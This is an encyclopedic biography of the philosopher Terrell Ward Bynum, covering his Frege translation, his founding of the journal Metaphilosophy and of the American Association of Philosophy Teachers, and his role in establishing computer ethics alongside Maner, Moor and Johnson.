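# Terrell Ward Bynum: philosopher, editor and historian of computer ethics

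## Education and the Frege translation, 1959 to 1972

Terrell Ward Bynum (born 1941) is an American philosopher, editor and translator, best known for helping to turn computer ethics into an academic field. Computer ethics, which the philosopher Walter Maner named in the 1970s, is the study of moral questions that computers create, change or make worse. Bynum founded a research centre for the subject at Southern Connecticut State University in New Haven and later wrote much of its history. Earlier, he founded the journal *Metaphilosophy* and translated the 1879 book in which Gottlob Frege (1848–1925), a mathematician at the University of Jena in Germany, set out a new kind of symbolic logic.

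### From chemistry to Frege

Most of what is known about Bynum in these years comes from his own recollections and from biographical entries, which trace his interest in the ultimate nature of the universe to a home chemistry set. In 1959 he went to the University of Delaware to study chemistry. Two years later the philosopher Bernard Baumrin started the Delaware Seminars in Philosophy of Science, a lecture series that brought in the internationally known philosophers of science Carl Hempel, Adolf Grünbaum and Ernest Nagel. The lectures impressed Bynum enough that he took up philosophy as a second subject, with Baumrin as his logic teacher and mentor. He graduated in 1963 with a bachelor's degree in each field. His senior thesis used symbolic logic to derive a complex acid-base algorithm from the laws of thermodynamics.

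Bynum also discovered Frege while at Delaware. Many people told him that Frege was the greatest logician since Aristotle, yet hardly anything was known about his life, and some of his most important logical work had not been translated into English. Bynum resolved to write a biography and translate the work if he ever got the chance.

He spent 1963–64 on a Fulbright fellowship at the University of Bristol, studying philosophy of science with Stephan Körner, and then entered Princeton's graduate programme in the history and philosophy of science. His teachers there included Thomas Kuhn for the history of science, Hempel for its philosophy, Alonzo Church for logic and Richard Rorty for analytic philosophy. Rorty's seminar later gave him the idea for his journal. Princeton awarded him a master's degree in 1966. *Terrell Ward Bynum, PhD*, from Marquis Who's Who, lists it as a Master of Philosophy,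 while other biographical entries list a Master of Arts. He left in 1967 without a doctorate and completed one elsewhere in 1986. The departure date fits his memoir, *Creating the Journal Metaphilosophy* (Bynum 2011), which dates the journal's founding to autumn 1968, after an accident he had a year after leaving graduate school.

Bynum lacked a doctorate because the manuscript on Frege that he had begun as his dissertation outgrew that purpose. Biographical accounts say that the project began to progress rapidly in the summer of 1965, when he was in Europe and interviewed Bertrand Russell and Rudolf Carnap. Russell had written to Frege in 1902 to tell him that Frege's system for founding arithmetic on logic contained a contradiction, now called Russell's paradox. Carnap had attended Frege's lectures at Jena as a student.

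The Russell interview is the harder of the two to confirm. BRACERS, the catalogue of Russell's correspondence at McMaster University in Canada, has three relevant entries. *Record Detail for 7622* (2014) excerpts a letter of 2 July 1964 in which Russell told Bynum that he had not worked on Frege's writings for a long time and that "I doubt whether I should have anything more to say about them" than he had said in an appendix to his *Principles of Mathematics*. The date shows that Bynum was already pursuing Frege before he reached Princeton. By 6 April 1965 Russell was willing to meet, and BRACERS's *Record Detail for 7759* (2014) has him offering any time in late May or July. Bynum, who had wanted to ask about the paradox and the exchange of letters with Frege, had to cancel the appointment on 25 May, according to BRACERS's *Record Detail for 3832* (2005). July was still open, so a meeting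 that summer is quite possible, but the evidence for it comes from the biographical accounts, not from these letters.

Witnesses mattered because few of Frege's papers had survived. Michael Dummett, a leading British interpreter of Frege, wrote in the London Review of Books in 1980 that an American air raid on Münster in March 1945 destroyed all of Frege's manuscripts and the original letters to and from him. Typescripts of some of this material survived, but the papers were not published until 1969 and the correspondence not until 1976. Bynum did most of his work in 1966 and 1967, too early to use either edition.

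Bynum's best source was Ignacio Angelelli, who edited the German reprints of Frege's shorter works. Angelelli had recently visited Jena and come back with a photograph of Frege and a lot of material on Frege's career and private life, which he shared with Bynum. By the end of 1967 Bynum had most of a biography, a translation and an annotated bibliography, but the book took another five years to appear.

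### What Frege did in 1879

The project centred on Frege's *Begriffsschrift*, a booklet of eighty-eight pages. Frege wanted to know whether the truths of arithmetic follow from logic alone or need some support from experience. To find out, he had to write proofs with no gaps, but he explained in the booklet that the more complex the relations became, the less precisely he could express them in words. So he devised a written language whose first purpose was to expose "every presupposition that tries to sneak in unnoticed". He compared it to a microscope, which is useless for most of what the eye does but far better at seeing fine detail.

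Logicians since Aristotle had mostly split a sentence into a subject and a predicate. Frege split it into a function and an argument, terms he took from mathematics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Logic* (2023) gives his example, "hydrogen is lighter than carbon dioxide". If "hydrogen" is the replaceable part, or argument, the function is "being lighter than carbon dioxide". If "carbon dioxide" is the argument, the function is "being heavier than hydrogen". The same content allows both analyses, whereas earlier logicians had looked for a single correct one.

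This flexibility allowed for quantifiers, signs for "every" and "some" that show which places in a sentence they govern. They let a logician distinguish "for every number there is a larger one", which is true, from "there is a number larger than every number", which is false. Such statements are common in mathematics. Frege also stated nine axioms and a single explicit rule of inference, *modus ponens*, which allows one to infer A from B and "if B then A". In the last part of the booklet he used the system to define what it means for one thing to follow another in a sequence, his first step towards deriving arithmetic from logic.

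Scholars dispute how much of this was new. Jean van Heijenoort, who edited the anthology containing the first complete English translation, thought the booklet "perhaps the most important single work ever written in logic". The Stanford entry cites Hilary Putnam and George Boolos as philosophers who resist giving Frege all the credit, since George Boole, Charles Sanders Peirce, Ernst Schröder and others were also building symbolic logics in the nineteenth century. Heck (2019), in *Formal Arithmetic Before Grundgesetze*, grants Boolos's point that there had been significant earlier work, but holds that no one could subject everyday mathematical concepts and arguments to logical analysis before 1879.

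### How the notation works

Frege's formulas spread down the page as well as across it. To write "if B then A", he put A at the end of an upper horizontal line and B at the end of a lower one, and joined the two with a vertical line, the conditional stroke:

```
├──┬── A
   └── B
```

The short upright at the far left is the judgement stroke. It marks the whole as something the writer asserts; without it, the formula merely presents a thought for consideration. Frege defined the conditional stroke by going through the four possible combinations of A and B. He spoke of affirming and denying them, where a modern textbook has "true" and "false":

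| A | B | "If B then A" |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | allowed |
| true | false | allowed |
| false | true | excluded |
| false | false | allowed |

So the formula excludes only the case where B holds and A does not. In one of Frege's examples, B is "the moon is in quadrature with the sun" (at a right angle to it, as seen from the earth) and A is "the moon appears as a semicircle". The formula rules out a moon in quadrature that does not look like a semicircle. It leaves open whether the moon is in quadrature, and it does not imply that one fact causes the other. Frege pointed out that the conditional also holds if A is "3 × 7 = 21" and B is "the sun is shining", because A is true whatever the weather.

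A second formula shows what happens when one conditional sits inside another. It is "if a, then if b, a", the first axiom of the system:

```
├──┬──┬── a
   │  └── b
   └───── a
```

The leftmost stroke is the main one, so the reader starts at the bottom and reads "if a, then (if b, then a)", or a → (b → a) in linear notation. By Frege's rule for three-line formulas, this excludes only the case in which both lower terms are true and the top one is false. Here a is both the bottom term and the top one, so it would have to be true and false at once. That is impossible, which is why the formula can serve as a law of logic. An everyday instance is "if it is raining, then if today is Tuesday, it is raining".

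Hardly anyone liked the look of Frege's notation. The English logician John Venn, reviewing the booklet in 1880, found the system "cumbrous and inconvenient". Schröder, the leading German follower of Boole, complained that the formulas were clumsy and wasted space, and thought Frege had mostly repeated the work of Boole's school. Frege was unmoved, writing in 1896 that "the comfort of the typesetter is certainly not the summum bonum".

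Bynum took Frege's side, and he has had some support since. Schlimm (2017), in *On Frege's Begriffsschrift notation for propositional logic*, argues that the layout is clearer than its reputation suggests. If one of Frege's formulas is rotated a quarter-turn clockwise, it becomes, with small changes, the tree diagram that logicians now use to show a formula's structure. A reader can find the main connective at once, without counting brackets. In defending the two-dimensional layout, Schlimm cites an example he finds convincing from Bynum's editorial comment on page 97 of the translation, where Frege explains the purpose of his notation. A referee for Schlimm's article added that the layout works as a kind of picture, in which A visibly rests on B. This support did not revive the notation, and Schlimm knows of no author except Frege who used it in a published work on logic.

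### The 1972 volume

In 1972 Clarendon Press, an imprint of Oxford University Press, published Bynum's work as *Conceptual Notation and Related Articles*, a 291-page book priced at £9.50. Bynum translated *Begriffsschrift* as "conceptual notation". His biography of Frege and his introduction take up roughly the first eighty pages, and the translation of the 1879 booklet takes up a little over a hundred. The bibliography covers 1873 to 1966 and fills almost fifty pages.

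Between these parts, Bynum included reviews of the booklet, among them those by Schröder, Venn and Carl Theodor Michaëlis. He also translated three short pieces by Frege. The first was a lecture of January 1879 on applications of the notation. The other two, an article and a lecture from 1882, responded to the reviews by explaining what the notation was for and why science needed one. English readers could now follow both sides of the dispute in one book, although it omits Frege's two direct replies to Schröder, which journals had rejected and which were published only after his death.

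Bynum described the reception of the booklet as unfavourable, even tragic. The historian Risto Vilkko disagreed in 1998, arguing that the reviews were not generally hostile and that Michaëlis's was mostly positive. Schlimm reports both views and notes, as Vilkko concedes, that all six reviews criticised the notation. Bynum's word "tragic" seems too strong for the tone of the reviews, but it is more accurate for their effect on Frege. In a letter of August 1882, Frege complained that he was caught in a vicious circle, because people wanted to see what the notation could do before they would learn it, and he could not show them until they had.

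Bynum's translation of *Begriffsschrift* was the second of the two complete English versions listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chronological Catalog of Frege's Work*. The first was Stefan Bauer-Mengelberg's, in van Heijenoort's anthology *From Frege to Gödel* (1967). Before that, English readers had only the first twelve sections, which Peter Geach and Max Black published in a 1952 selection of Frege's writings. These sections cover the symbols but not the derivations. There was therefore no complete English translation when Bynum made his resolution at Delaware, but Bauer-Mengelberg's appeared in the year Bynum left Princeton. On the catalogue's evidence, Bynum's was the first complete translation in a volume devoted to Frege.

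Two of the related articles had also appeared in English before Bynum translated them. J. M. Bartlett translated the 1882 article in 1964, and V. H. Dudman translated the 1882 lecture in 1968. The catalogue lists only Bynum's English version of the 1879 lecture on applications.

The translators also disagreed on the title. Van Heijenoort's anthology uses "ideography" because Philip Jourdain had used that word in a 1912 paper that Frege read and annotated without objecting to it. The most literal rendering is "concept script", which the Stanford catalogue uses, and many scholars now keep the German "Begriffsschrift". Bynum's "conceptual notation" has lasted better in the titles of the shorter pieces. The Stanford entry on Frege's logic still calls the 1882 lecture "On the Aim of the 'Conceptual Notation'", as Bynum did.

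Corcoran and Levin (1973) reviewed the book in *Philosophy of Science*, under the title *Gottlob Frege. Conceptual notation and related articles*. A remark Dummett made seven years later is better evidence of the book's standing. Reviewing a new edition of Geach and Black's selection in the *London Review of Books*, he asked why the editors had dropped one article because it was available elsewhere but kept their extract from *Begriffsschrift*, when "the whole work is translated in a volume by Bynum". He suspected a commercial reason, since Bynum had a different publisher. Dummett did not assess the translation's quality, but he treated it as the obvious place to send a reader who wanted the complete text, and did not mention Bauer-Mengelberg's.

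Scholars have continued to use the book, often for the material published with the translation. The compiler of the Stanford catalogue names it first among the four works used to assemble and check the list of Frege's writings. Heck cites Schröder's review under the date 1972, the year of Bynum's volume, and Schlimm quotes from Bynum's versions of Schröder and of Frege's 1882 lecture.

Oxford later reissued the book in its Oxford Scholarly Classics series. Biographical accounts of Bynum date the reissue to 2002, but Bowker's trade record for the hardback *Conceptual Notation and Related Articles* (2000) gives December 2000. The record has the same ISBN as the 1972 edition, so it does not settle which date is right.

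## Metaphilosophy and the philosophy teachers' association, 1968 to 1993

When the Frege book came out in 1972, Bynum had been editing a philosophy journal for more than two years. Most of the story of its founding comes from his 2011 memoir and from biographical entries that follow it.

### From Rorty's seminar to the first issue

The idea dates from the mid-1960s, when Bynum attended Richard Rorty's Princeton seminar on the history of analytic philosophy. Rorty was trying out articles for *The Linguistic Turn* (1967), an anthology on the proposal to treat philosophical problems as problems about language. According to a review of the biography *Richard Rorty: The Making of an American Philosopher*, Rorty had earlier wondered how to bring analytic and non-analytic philosophers together. By the time of the seminar, he was asking why anyone should be an analytic philosopher at all.

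Bynum recalled that he and the other students "were amazed at Professor Rorty's ability to 'stand back' from philosophy" and compare its branches, schools and methods. He thought articles that did this deserved their own journal, and was surprised to find that none existed. He meant to start one in ten or twenty years, once he had established himself.

An eye injury in August 1968 brought the plan forward. Bynum describes lying on his back for several weeks after surgery, bored and looking for something constructive to do. He asked Bernard Baumrin, his old logic teacher at Delaware, for advice. Baumrin told him to persuade some famous philosophers to serve as consulting editors, then send a proposal to Basil Blackwell, the Oxford firm that published *Mind*. The advice was shrewd, because Bynum was twenty-seven, with no doctorate and an unpublished book. He wrote to Blackwell in late 1968,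 Blackwell accepted, and the first issue of *Metaphilosophy* appeared in January 1970, which is why some accounts date the journal to 1968 and others to 1970.

A 1971 advertisement lists thirty-three consulting editors, including Noam Chomsky, Gilbert Ryle, Wilfrid Sellars and Jaakko Hintikka. Bynum also recruited people he already knew to the board, among them Baumrin, Stephan Körner, who had taught him at Bristol, and Ignacio Angelelli, who had given him the material on Frege's life.

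### What the journal published

Bynum wanted articles on the nature of philosophy, how its schools and branches relate to one another, and how it relates to other disciplines. Some articles in the first volume fit that description closely. W. V. Quine wrote on philosophical progress in the theory of language, and Jon Moline on whether philosophy can be neutral. Other contributions, such as Hilary Putnam's "Is Semantics Possible?" and Monroe Beardsley's "The Aesthetic Point of View", could have appeared in a general philosophy journal.

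The volume also contained Robert Brumbaugh's "Applied Metaphysics and Social Unrest". In 1969, while preparing the first issues, Bynum had begun to accept articles on social unrest, the teaching of philosophy and applied philosophy, which uses philosophical methods on practical problems. By about 1975 the journal's stated scope included these subjects. An advertisement from that time lists "philosophy and social action" and "teaching philosophy" alongside philosophical methods, schools and movements, and includes a call for work on the sociology of philosophy. A special issue on computer ethics in 1985 was therefore less of a departure than the journal's title might suggest.

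The journal did well. In 1977 *Choice*, a magazine for librarians, called it one of the top philosophy journals in English.

### Who coined "metaphilosophy"?

The word "metaphilosophy" was almost thirty years old when Bynum chose it as the journal's title. He says "I made up the word", and he may well have believed that he had.

Szubka (2022), in *Uwagi o genezie i koncepcjach metafilozofii* ("Remarks on the origin and conceptions of metaphilosophy"), traces the word "metaphilosophy" to discussions of *Philosophy as a Science*, a 1941 book by the American philosopher Curt John Ducasse. Ducasse did not use the word himself, but Carl Hempel called the book a "stimulating study in meta-philosophy" in a short notice that same year. In a 1942 review in *Mind*, Morris Lazerowitz, a philosopher at Smith College in Massachusetts, wrote that the most important philosophical question might be why no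 philosophical dispute is ever settled, a problem he called "metaphilosophical". Mieczysław Choynowski used the Polish equivalent in 1948, also in an article on Ducasse. *The Beginnings of Metaphilosophy* points to earlier traces, including the adjective "metaphilosophical" in letters by the French philosopher Jacques Maritain.

Szubka thinks "metaphilosophy" was a natural coinage, because philosophers had recently taken up "metalanguage", "metalogic" and similar terms. Bynum could therefore have come up with the word independently, but his education makes that less likely. Hempel had taught him at Princeton, and Rorty had published an article called "Recent Metaphilosophy" in 1961, several years before the seminar that gave Bynum his idea. Lazerowitz had also used the word in a book title, *Studies in metaphilosophy* (1964). Perhaps Bynum had heard the word at Princeton and forgotten where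 it came from. Either way, he was not the first to use it, although his journal must have introduced it to many philosophers.

He also used the term more broadly than his predecessors. Rorty's 1961 article treated metaphilosophy as reflection on three claims that cannot all be true. The first is that nobody can win or lose a game whose players may change the rules whenever they like. The second is that philosophers are in that position, because the words they use to state what would settle an argument mean different things to different philosophers. The third is that philosophers do win and lose arguments, because some philosophical positions prove weaker than others.

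Lazerowitz had an even narrower project. In a note on the word "metaphilosophy", which the journal requested for its first issue, he defined it as an investigation of the nature of philosophy with the central aim of explaining "the absence of uncontested philosophical claims and arguments". *The Beginnings of Metaphilosophy* reports that his wife, the philosopher Alice Ambrose, remembered the invitation as entirely unexpected, while Szubka has her recalling his surprise at a journal with that title. By 1971 he was on the board of consulting editors, and in an article in *Metaphilosophy* that year he complained that the name had won "unexpected popularity" while philosophers neglected the investigation it stood for.

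Lazerowitz began his explanation of the endless disagreement with the fact that philosophers do not run experiments. He took their claims to be a priori, meaning that their truth does not depend on observation, and he argued that a claim that is true whatever the world is like contains no information about it. On this view, a philosopher who announces that chance is only a hidden cause is proposing a new use for the word "chance" and mistaking it for a discovery. Lazerowitz thought unconscious wishes and fears lay behind such proposals, so he did not expect philosophers to agree.

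Szubka objects that a claim that is true in every possible situation is also true in the actual one, so it may still be about the world. If so, Lazerowitz had defended one more contestable philosophical theory rather than explaining philosophy from the outside, as he had intended. William L. Reese, Bynum's co-editor, had reached a similar conclusion in a 1990 article.

### Reese and the end of Bynum's editorship

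The journal's co-founder was William Reese, though some accounts call him "Richard Reese". He and Bynum signed the editors' introduction to the first issue, and the 1971 advertisement lists them both as editors. According to The Carillon's obituary, *William L. Reese II, Ph.D*, he taught philosophy at the State University of New York at Albany, wrote a *Dictionary of Philosophy and Religion*, and died in 2017. The journal received manuscripts at an Albany address.

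The two men had probably known each other since Bynum was an undergraduate. PhilArchive's *Results for 'Alan Willard Reese'* lists a printed discussion from the Delaware Seminars of 1961–62 whose participants include Baumrin, "Bynum T." and "Reese W.". The logician Alan Ross Anderson also took part and later joined the journal's board.

The evidence suggests that Bynum founded the journal and that he and Reese were its first editors, though Reese could also be called a founder, depending on how the word is used. According to the only detailed account, Bynum had the idea and proposed it to Blackwell. In the summary of his memoir, he thanks his wife, his best friend and his undergraduate mentor. Reese was an editor from the first issue and was still a co-editor in about 1975, when the advertisement listed Harold Morick, previously the review editor, as a third.

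Sources also disagree on whether Bynum stopped editing the journal in 1992 or 1993. Marquis Who's Who lists him as editor-in-chief from 1968 to 1992. Other biographical entries say that he stayed until 1993, then handed the journal to Armen Marsoobian, a colleague at Southern Connecticut State University, because his research centre was taking up too much of his time. Both dates could be right if 1992 was the last full year he edited, but no source says so.

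### The philosophy teachers

Bynum's interest in teaching soon extended beyond the journal. The American Association of Philosophy Teachers (AAPT) explains in its history that students during the Vietnam War were demanding courses "relevant" to their lives and urgent social problems. The publisher's description of a volume edited by Bynum and Wilson (2012) gives a different reason for what it calls the "philosophy teaching movement". It says that American colleges were enrolling many "nontraditional" students who would not previously have gone to college, and philosophers had to work out how to teach them. The two explanations are compatible, but the first implies that students needed new subjects, while the second implies that they may have needed the old subjects taught in a new way.

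By 1974 Bynum had decided that the United States needed a national conference on teaching philosophy. He hoped it would improve the traditional courses and help take applied philosophy to places that seldom had any, including elementary schools, technical colleges, public libraries, prisons and old people's homes. His planning committee included teachers from every level, from elementary school to university, and a representative of the American Philosophical Association, the profession's main body.

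The National Workshop-Conference on Teaching Philosophy, held at Union College in Schenectady, New York, in August 1976, lasted five days and drew more than 300 people from the United States, Canada and Japan. Bynum and Arnold Wilson, who later became president of the AAPT, edited a volume of papers from it. The contributors included Paul Feyerabend, best known for attacking the idea of a single scientific method, and the feminist philosopher Alison Jaggar. In 1979 the *Proceedings and Addresses of the American Philosophical Association* described the volume's conclusions as ranging "from radical to conservative in content, and interesting to brilliant in quality". The publisher chose that line to advertise the 2012 edition, so it is not a balanced sample of opinion, but it suggests that the conference had not settled on one programme for reform.

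At the closing session the participants asked Bynum's committee to hold another conference in two years. The committee held it at Union College in August 1978, where the participants asked for a permanent organisation. Bynum chaired the steering committee that set it up. He also helped to fund the movement's publishing through Helvetia Press, a small company that he and his wife ran to publish teaching materials from the conferences.

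In 1979 Bynum wrote the association's constitution and articles of incorporation, and filed the papers that made it a non-profit corporation in New York State. Article II commits it to improving philosophy teaching "at all educational levels", which keeps the breadth of the 1976 plan. It also provides for research on teaching, public discussions, and publishing articles and reports. The association held its first official conference, the third in the series, at the University of Toledo in Ohio in August 1980.

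The AAPT nevertheless gives 1976 as its founding year, and its 24th president, Renée Smith, counts 2026 as its 50th anniversary in *American Association of Philosophy Teachers Upcoming 50th Anniversary* (Smith 2025). According to the association's own chronology, however, nobody asked for a membership organisation until the end of the 1978 conference, so the anniversary is really that of the first workshop-conference.

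AAPT's *Conference* lists twenty-four numbered conferences up to 2024, nearly all two years apart, and announces a 50th-anniversary meeting at Eastern Michigan University.

### Bynum's offices in the association

Bynum became the AAPT's first executive director at the Toledo conference in 1980. The association's history says that he held the post for four years, which would take him to 1984. One biographical entry gives his dates as 1980 to 1982 in its opening summary, but later says he served four years. The two texts share whole paragraphs almost word for word and probably derive from a single account, so their agreement on four years is weaker evidence than it would be from independent sources.

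He remained on the board until 1994, as vice-president in 1989–90, president in 1991–92 and past president in 1993–94. The association's list of past presidents also includes him for 1979–80, but its narrative history omits that term. The list clearly dates from 1987 or later, since it gives his affiliation as Southern Connecticut State University, which he joined that year. Versions of the list also differ for 1985–86, with Richard Wright on the AAPT's general page and Richard Ladd on its history page. An early presidency is plausible because he was then setting up the organisation, but the list alone is weak evidence for it.

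### Teaching posts and a doctorate on Aristotle

Bynum built up the journal and the association without a settled position at a major research university. Marquis Who's Who lists his employers before 1987 as Dutchess College of the State University of New York, Ramapo College, the State University of New York at Albany and American University, but does not date the posts. The AAPT was incorporated in Dutchess County in 1979, possibly because of his post at Dutchess College, though this is only a guess.

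In 1982, aged forty-one, he became a student again, at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York. He earned a Master of Philosophy degree there in 1984 and his doctorate in 1986. His supervisor was Baumrin.

Bynum (1986) turned from Frege to Aristotle for his thesis, *Aristotle's Theory of Human Action*, which set out to explain how Aristotle thought people come to act. Because Aristotle treated actions as one kind of voluntary behaviour, Bynum began by comparing the accounts of voluntary behaviour in the *Nicomachean Ethics* and the *Eudemian Ethics*. He then discussed perception. In Aristotle's view, perceptions and the traces they leave trigger desires, which set animals and people moving. Bynum distinguished several kinds of desire, including appetites, emotions and wishes.

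So far the explanation covers dogs and small children as well as adults. In Bynum's reading, adult action is distinguished by deliberation, choice and the "practical syllogism", a pattern of reasoning that leads from a general principle and a particular fact to an action. In one of Aristotle's examples, a person who accepts that everything sweet ought to be tasted, and sees that this thing is sweet, tastes it unless prevented. Bynum constructed a model of how such reasoning works.

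He applied the results to the problem of free will. If perceptions trigger desires and desires produce behaviour, it is not obvious how a person could be free to do otherwise. Bynum argued that Aristotle had noticed this difficulty, though many readers have supposed he had not, and that Aristotle's theory offered "a promising philosophical basis for its solution". Aristotle's account of human action later helped shape Bynum's own ethics.

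## Building computer ethics as a field, 1978 to 2013

In 1978, the year of his second conference on teaching philosophy, Bynum attended a workshop on computer ethics, which hardly anyone taught at the time. Walter Maner, a philosopher at Old Dominion University in Virginia, ran the workshop, and by all accounts it changed the course of Bynum's career.

### Maner's workshop and the Starter Kit

According to Bynum's *A Very Short History of Computer Ethics* (2000), Maner was teaching medical ethics in 1976 when he noticed that cases involving computers often raised considerations that other cases did not, though Bynum gives no examples. This led Maner to name a separate branch of applied ethics, which he defined as covering problems "aggravated, transformed or created by computer technology". In *Unique Ethical Problems in Information Technology* (1996), Maner recalled that in 1976 he could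 hardly convince anyone that "computer ethics" was more than an oxymoron.

Maner convinced Bynum, who set out to spread computer ethics across the United States. In 1979 Bynum developed teaching materials and a university course, and in the early 1980s he gave talks and ran workshops of his own. He also encouraged Maner to reissue *A Starter Kit on Teaching Computer Ethics*, a booklet Maner had self-published in 1978. Bynum's Helvetia Press, which he had set up for another purpose, published it in 1980, and biographical accounts say that scores of schools and colleges acquired it.

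### What Bynum thought the problems were

Bynum explained computer ethics to newspaper readers in *A Discipline in its Infancy*, which the *Dallas Morning News* ran on 12 January 1982. He opened with an imaginary case in which a rock star has just died and a novelty company wants to sell souvenirs while the fans are still grieving. The company's computer searches the data banks of ticket agencies, record distributors and other firms for the fans' names, addresses, purchases and finances. Within 48 hours it is phoning them and playing the star's most emotional records, along with a sales pitch for T-shirts and posters. Within a week it has reached more than a million people.

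Bynum asked whether this was clever business, exploitation or an invasion of privacy, and left the question open. He chose the example well, because most of the steps look harmless on their own. The problem comes from combining records that people had given to different firms for different reasons, and doing it fast enough to reach them while they were still mourning.

He then described three concerns. The first was crime. He conceded that embezzlement, sabotage and fraud were centuries old, but said computers had made them more tempting, since a thief with the right passwords could rob a bank by telephone and erase the evidence. On privacy, he asked how much an employer should be able to find out about a secretary, from IQ scores and psychologists' reports to the motels on a credit card bill. Maner, whom he quoted, worried about the opposite problem, that secret codes were becoming so good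 that people might hide the truth for ever.

The third area was responsibility. Bynum thought that most so-called computer errors were human errors, such as a wrong entry or a flawed program, but that it could be hard to say who was responsible for them. For example, if an electric company's computer orders a disconnection and an elderly couple freezes to death, it may be unclear who is to blame. He knew of only a handful of American courses and centres on such questions, and predicted rapid growth.

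### The 1985 special issue

In 1983 Bynum used his journal, *Metaphilosophy*, to announce an essay competition on computer ethics, with a first prize of $500 and publication for the best half-dozen papers. Biographical accounts say he wanted to show other philosophers that the subject was a viable branch of applied ethics. The papers appeared in October 1985 as a special issue with its own cover and title, *Computers and Ethics*.

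Mitcham (1995), in *Computers, Information and Ethics*, lists the issue's five main articles. The first is the winning essay, by James Moor of Dartmouth College. Deborah Johnson, a philosopher then working on the field's first major textbook, asked whether anyone should own computer programs. John Snapper discussed responsibility for computer-based errors, William Bechtel asked whether responsibility could be attributed to computer systems themselves, and Dan Lloyd wrote on artificial intelligence and human value. Bynum also included book reviews, pieces on teaching and a bibliography. Two of the five articles addressed the third of his 1982 concerns, and none had privacy or crime in its title.

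Bynum says the issue quickly became the best-selling one in the journal's history. He was the editor and gives no figures, but the claim is plausible given the later standing of Moor's essay, which Mitcham called "influential and often cited". Johnson's *Computer Ethics* and an anthology she edited with Snapper came out in the same year, so teachers now had three books to choose from.

### Moor's argument

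Moor had come to computer ethics through programming. In an interview for the *Making A Difference Award (2003)*, given by the Association for Computing Machinery's computers and society group (ACM SIGCAS), he recalled writing logic exercises for students in the early 1970s and realising that he could secretly record what they did on Dartmouth's mainframe. He asked the college to require a warning, and it agreed.

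In *What Is Computer Ethics?*, Moor (1985) argued that "logical malleability" sets computers apart from other machines. People can shape a computer to do any activity that they can describe as inputs, outputs and logical operations connecting the two. They can also let its internal states stand for anything they like, so number-crunching is only one use of computers among many. Moor ruled out being cheap and plentiful as the distinguishing feature because pencils are too, and he ruled out getting smaller, faster and easier to use because the same is true of electric can openers.

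Moor argued that because computers can do almost anything, people will use them almost everywhere, and that computers will in time change the activities they were brought in to help with. People will then be able to act in ways that existing rules cover badly or not at all. He called this a policy vacuum, and thought that the central task of computer ethics was to work out what to do about it.

Applying a moral theory is usually not enough, he argued, because behind the policy vacuum there is often a conceptual muddle. His example was the protection of computer programs. At first this looks like a straightforward question about intellectual property, but it depends on what a program is:

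- If a program is like an idea or an algorithm, perhaps nobody can own it.
- If it is the expression of an idea, the traditional protection is copyright.
- If it is a process, the traditional protection is a patent.

It is also unclear whether the version of a program that a machine reads is a copy of the version that a person reads. The answers to such questions affect even the facts of a case, because they determine when two programs count as the same.

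Once the concepts are clear, someone still has to write a policy and justify it. Moor thought that comparing possible policies forces people to discover what they value, such as why intellectual property deserves protection. He drew on general ethics for rights and impartiality, and on science for the facts. He left some wrongs out of the field, such as the theft of a computer from an office, because people already know how to judge burglary.

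Moor admitted that not everyone shared the vision of a computer revolution behind his argument, so he added a second argument that did not depend on it. This was that people see what goes into a computer and what comes out, but seldom what happens in between. For example, American Airlines' reservation system, SABRE, sometimes suggested an American flight even when a better one was available. Even a programmer trying to be fair would have had to decide how to order the flights, and the travel agent would not have seen that decision either.

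Moor taught at Dartmouth from 1972 and died in 2024. Dartmouth's *Remembering James Moor, Trailblazing Scholar in the Philosophy of Computing* credits the essay with putting him at the forefront of the field.

### New problems or a new twist?

Maner agreed with Moor that computers raise special ethical issues, and he accepted that policy vacuums were enough to justify a discipline. But he pointed out that these vacuums are temporary, so the subject matter of anyone who studied them would constantly change. Some disputes also arise because existing policies conflict, and writing another policy will not resolve those.

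He wanted to show that some moral problems belong to computing alone. In his 1996 paper, he called a problem unique if it essentially involves computers, exploits some unique property of computers, and would not have arisen without them. He tested this by looking for a satisfactory analogy, meaning a case with another kind of machine from which people could readily carry over their moral intuitions. If there was none, he took the problem to be unique.

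One of Maner's cases was a hospital computer in Washington, D.C., that stored the number of days since 1 January 1900 in a space that could not hold a number above 32,767. On 19 September 1989 the count reached 32,768, the system collapsed, and the staff had to work by hand for a long time. Maner compared this with a car's odometer, which also runs out of digits and goes back to zero, but without affecting the engine or brakes. He concluded that the analogy fails because one corrupted number can bring down an entire computer system.

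Maner made a similar point about theft. A dishonest programmer who takes half a cent a month from each of 100,000 bank accounts makes $6,000 a year, and no customer loses enough to notice. Someone who copies a program gets a perfect copy, and the owner still has a working original. Maner therefore rejected a university administrator's claim that software piracy was ethically no different from shoplifting.

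Johnson had discussed computer ethics with Maner in the late 1970s and had already taken the other side in her 1985 textbook. According to Bynum, she held that computers "pose new versions of standard moral problems" and give a "new twist" to familiar issues of ownership, power, privacy and responsibility. On this view, people need to apply ordinary moral norms to unfamiliar situations but do not need new norms.

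Johnson and Maner could agree on every fact about the hospital and still disagree about what the case showed. Johnson could say that it raises old questions about whether the programmers took reasonable care and who should answer for the harm. Maner could reply that the old cases do not tell us how much care is reasonable when a single number can stop a hospital. Their dispute is about how much a problem has to change before it counts as a different problem, and Maner's test does not settle that. The test also allows only other machines as analogies, which rules out a clerk whose filing mistake paralyses an office, even though the clerk might be a closer match than an odometer.

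The answer mattered less than the argument suggests, because Maner also had what he called a weaker view, that computers transform some problems so much that they need separate study. He thought this was enough to justify the field, and it is close to Johnson's position. He had also dropped part of his original definition, because he no longer believed that problems merely aggravated by computers deserved special status. He admitted that after fifteen years the field still lacked a critical mass of core issues. Bynum's remarks on crime in 1982 had been closer to Johnson's view than to Maner's.

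### A centre and a conference in New Haven

In 1986, the year he finished his doctorate, Bynum began looking for a university that would let him build a research centre for computer ethics. He joined Southern Connecticut State University in 1987 and founded the Research Center on Computing and Society there in 1988. To bring together scholars who could work with the centre, he planned a conference with Maner, who was teaching computer science at Bowling Green State University in Ohio by 1991.

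The National Science Foundation recommended a grant of $13,755, starting in June 1989, to plan the conference and a clearinghouse on computer ethics. It called the request "very modest". A second grant helped to pay for the conference. Bynum and Maner chaired a planning committee of sixteen that included Moor, Johnson and Snapper, as well as computer security specialists such as Peter Neumann and Eugene Spafford.

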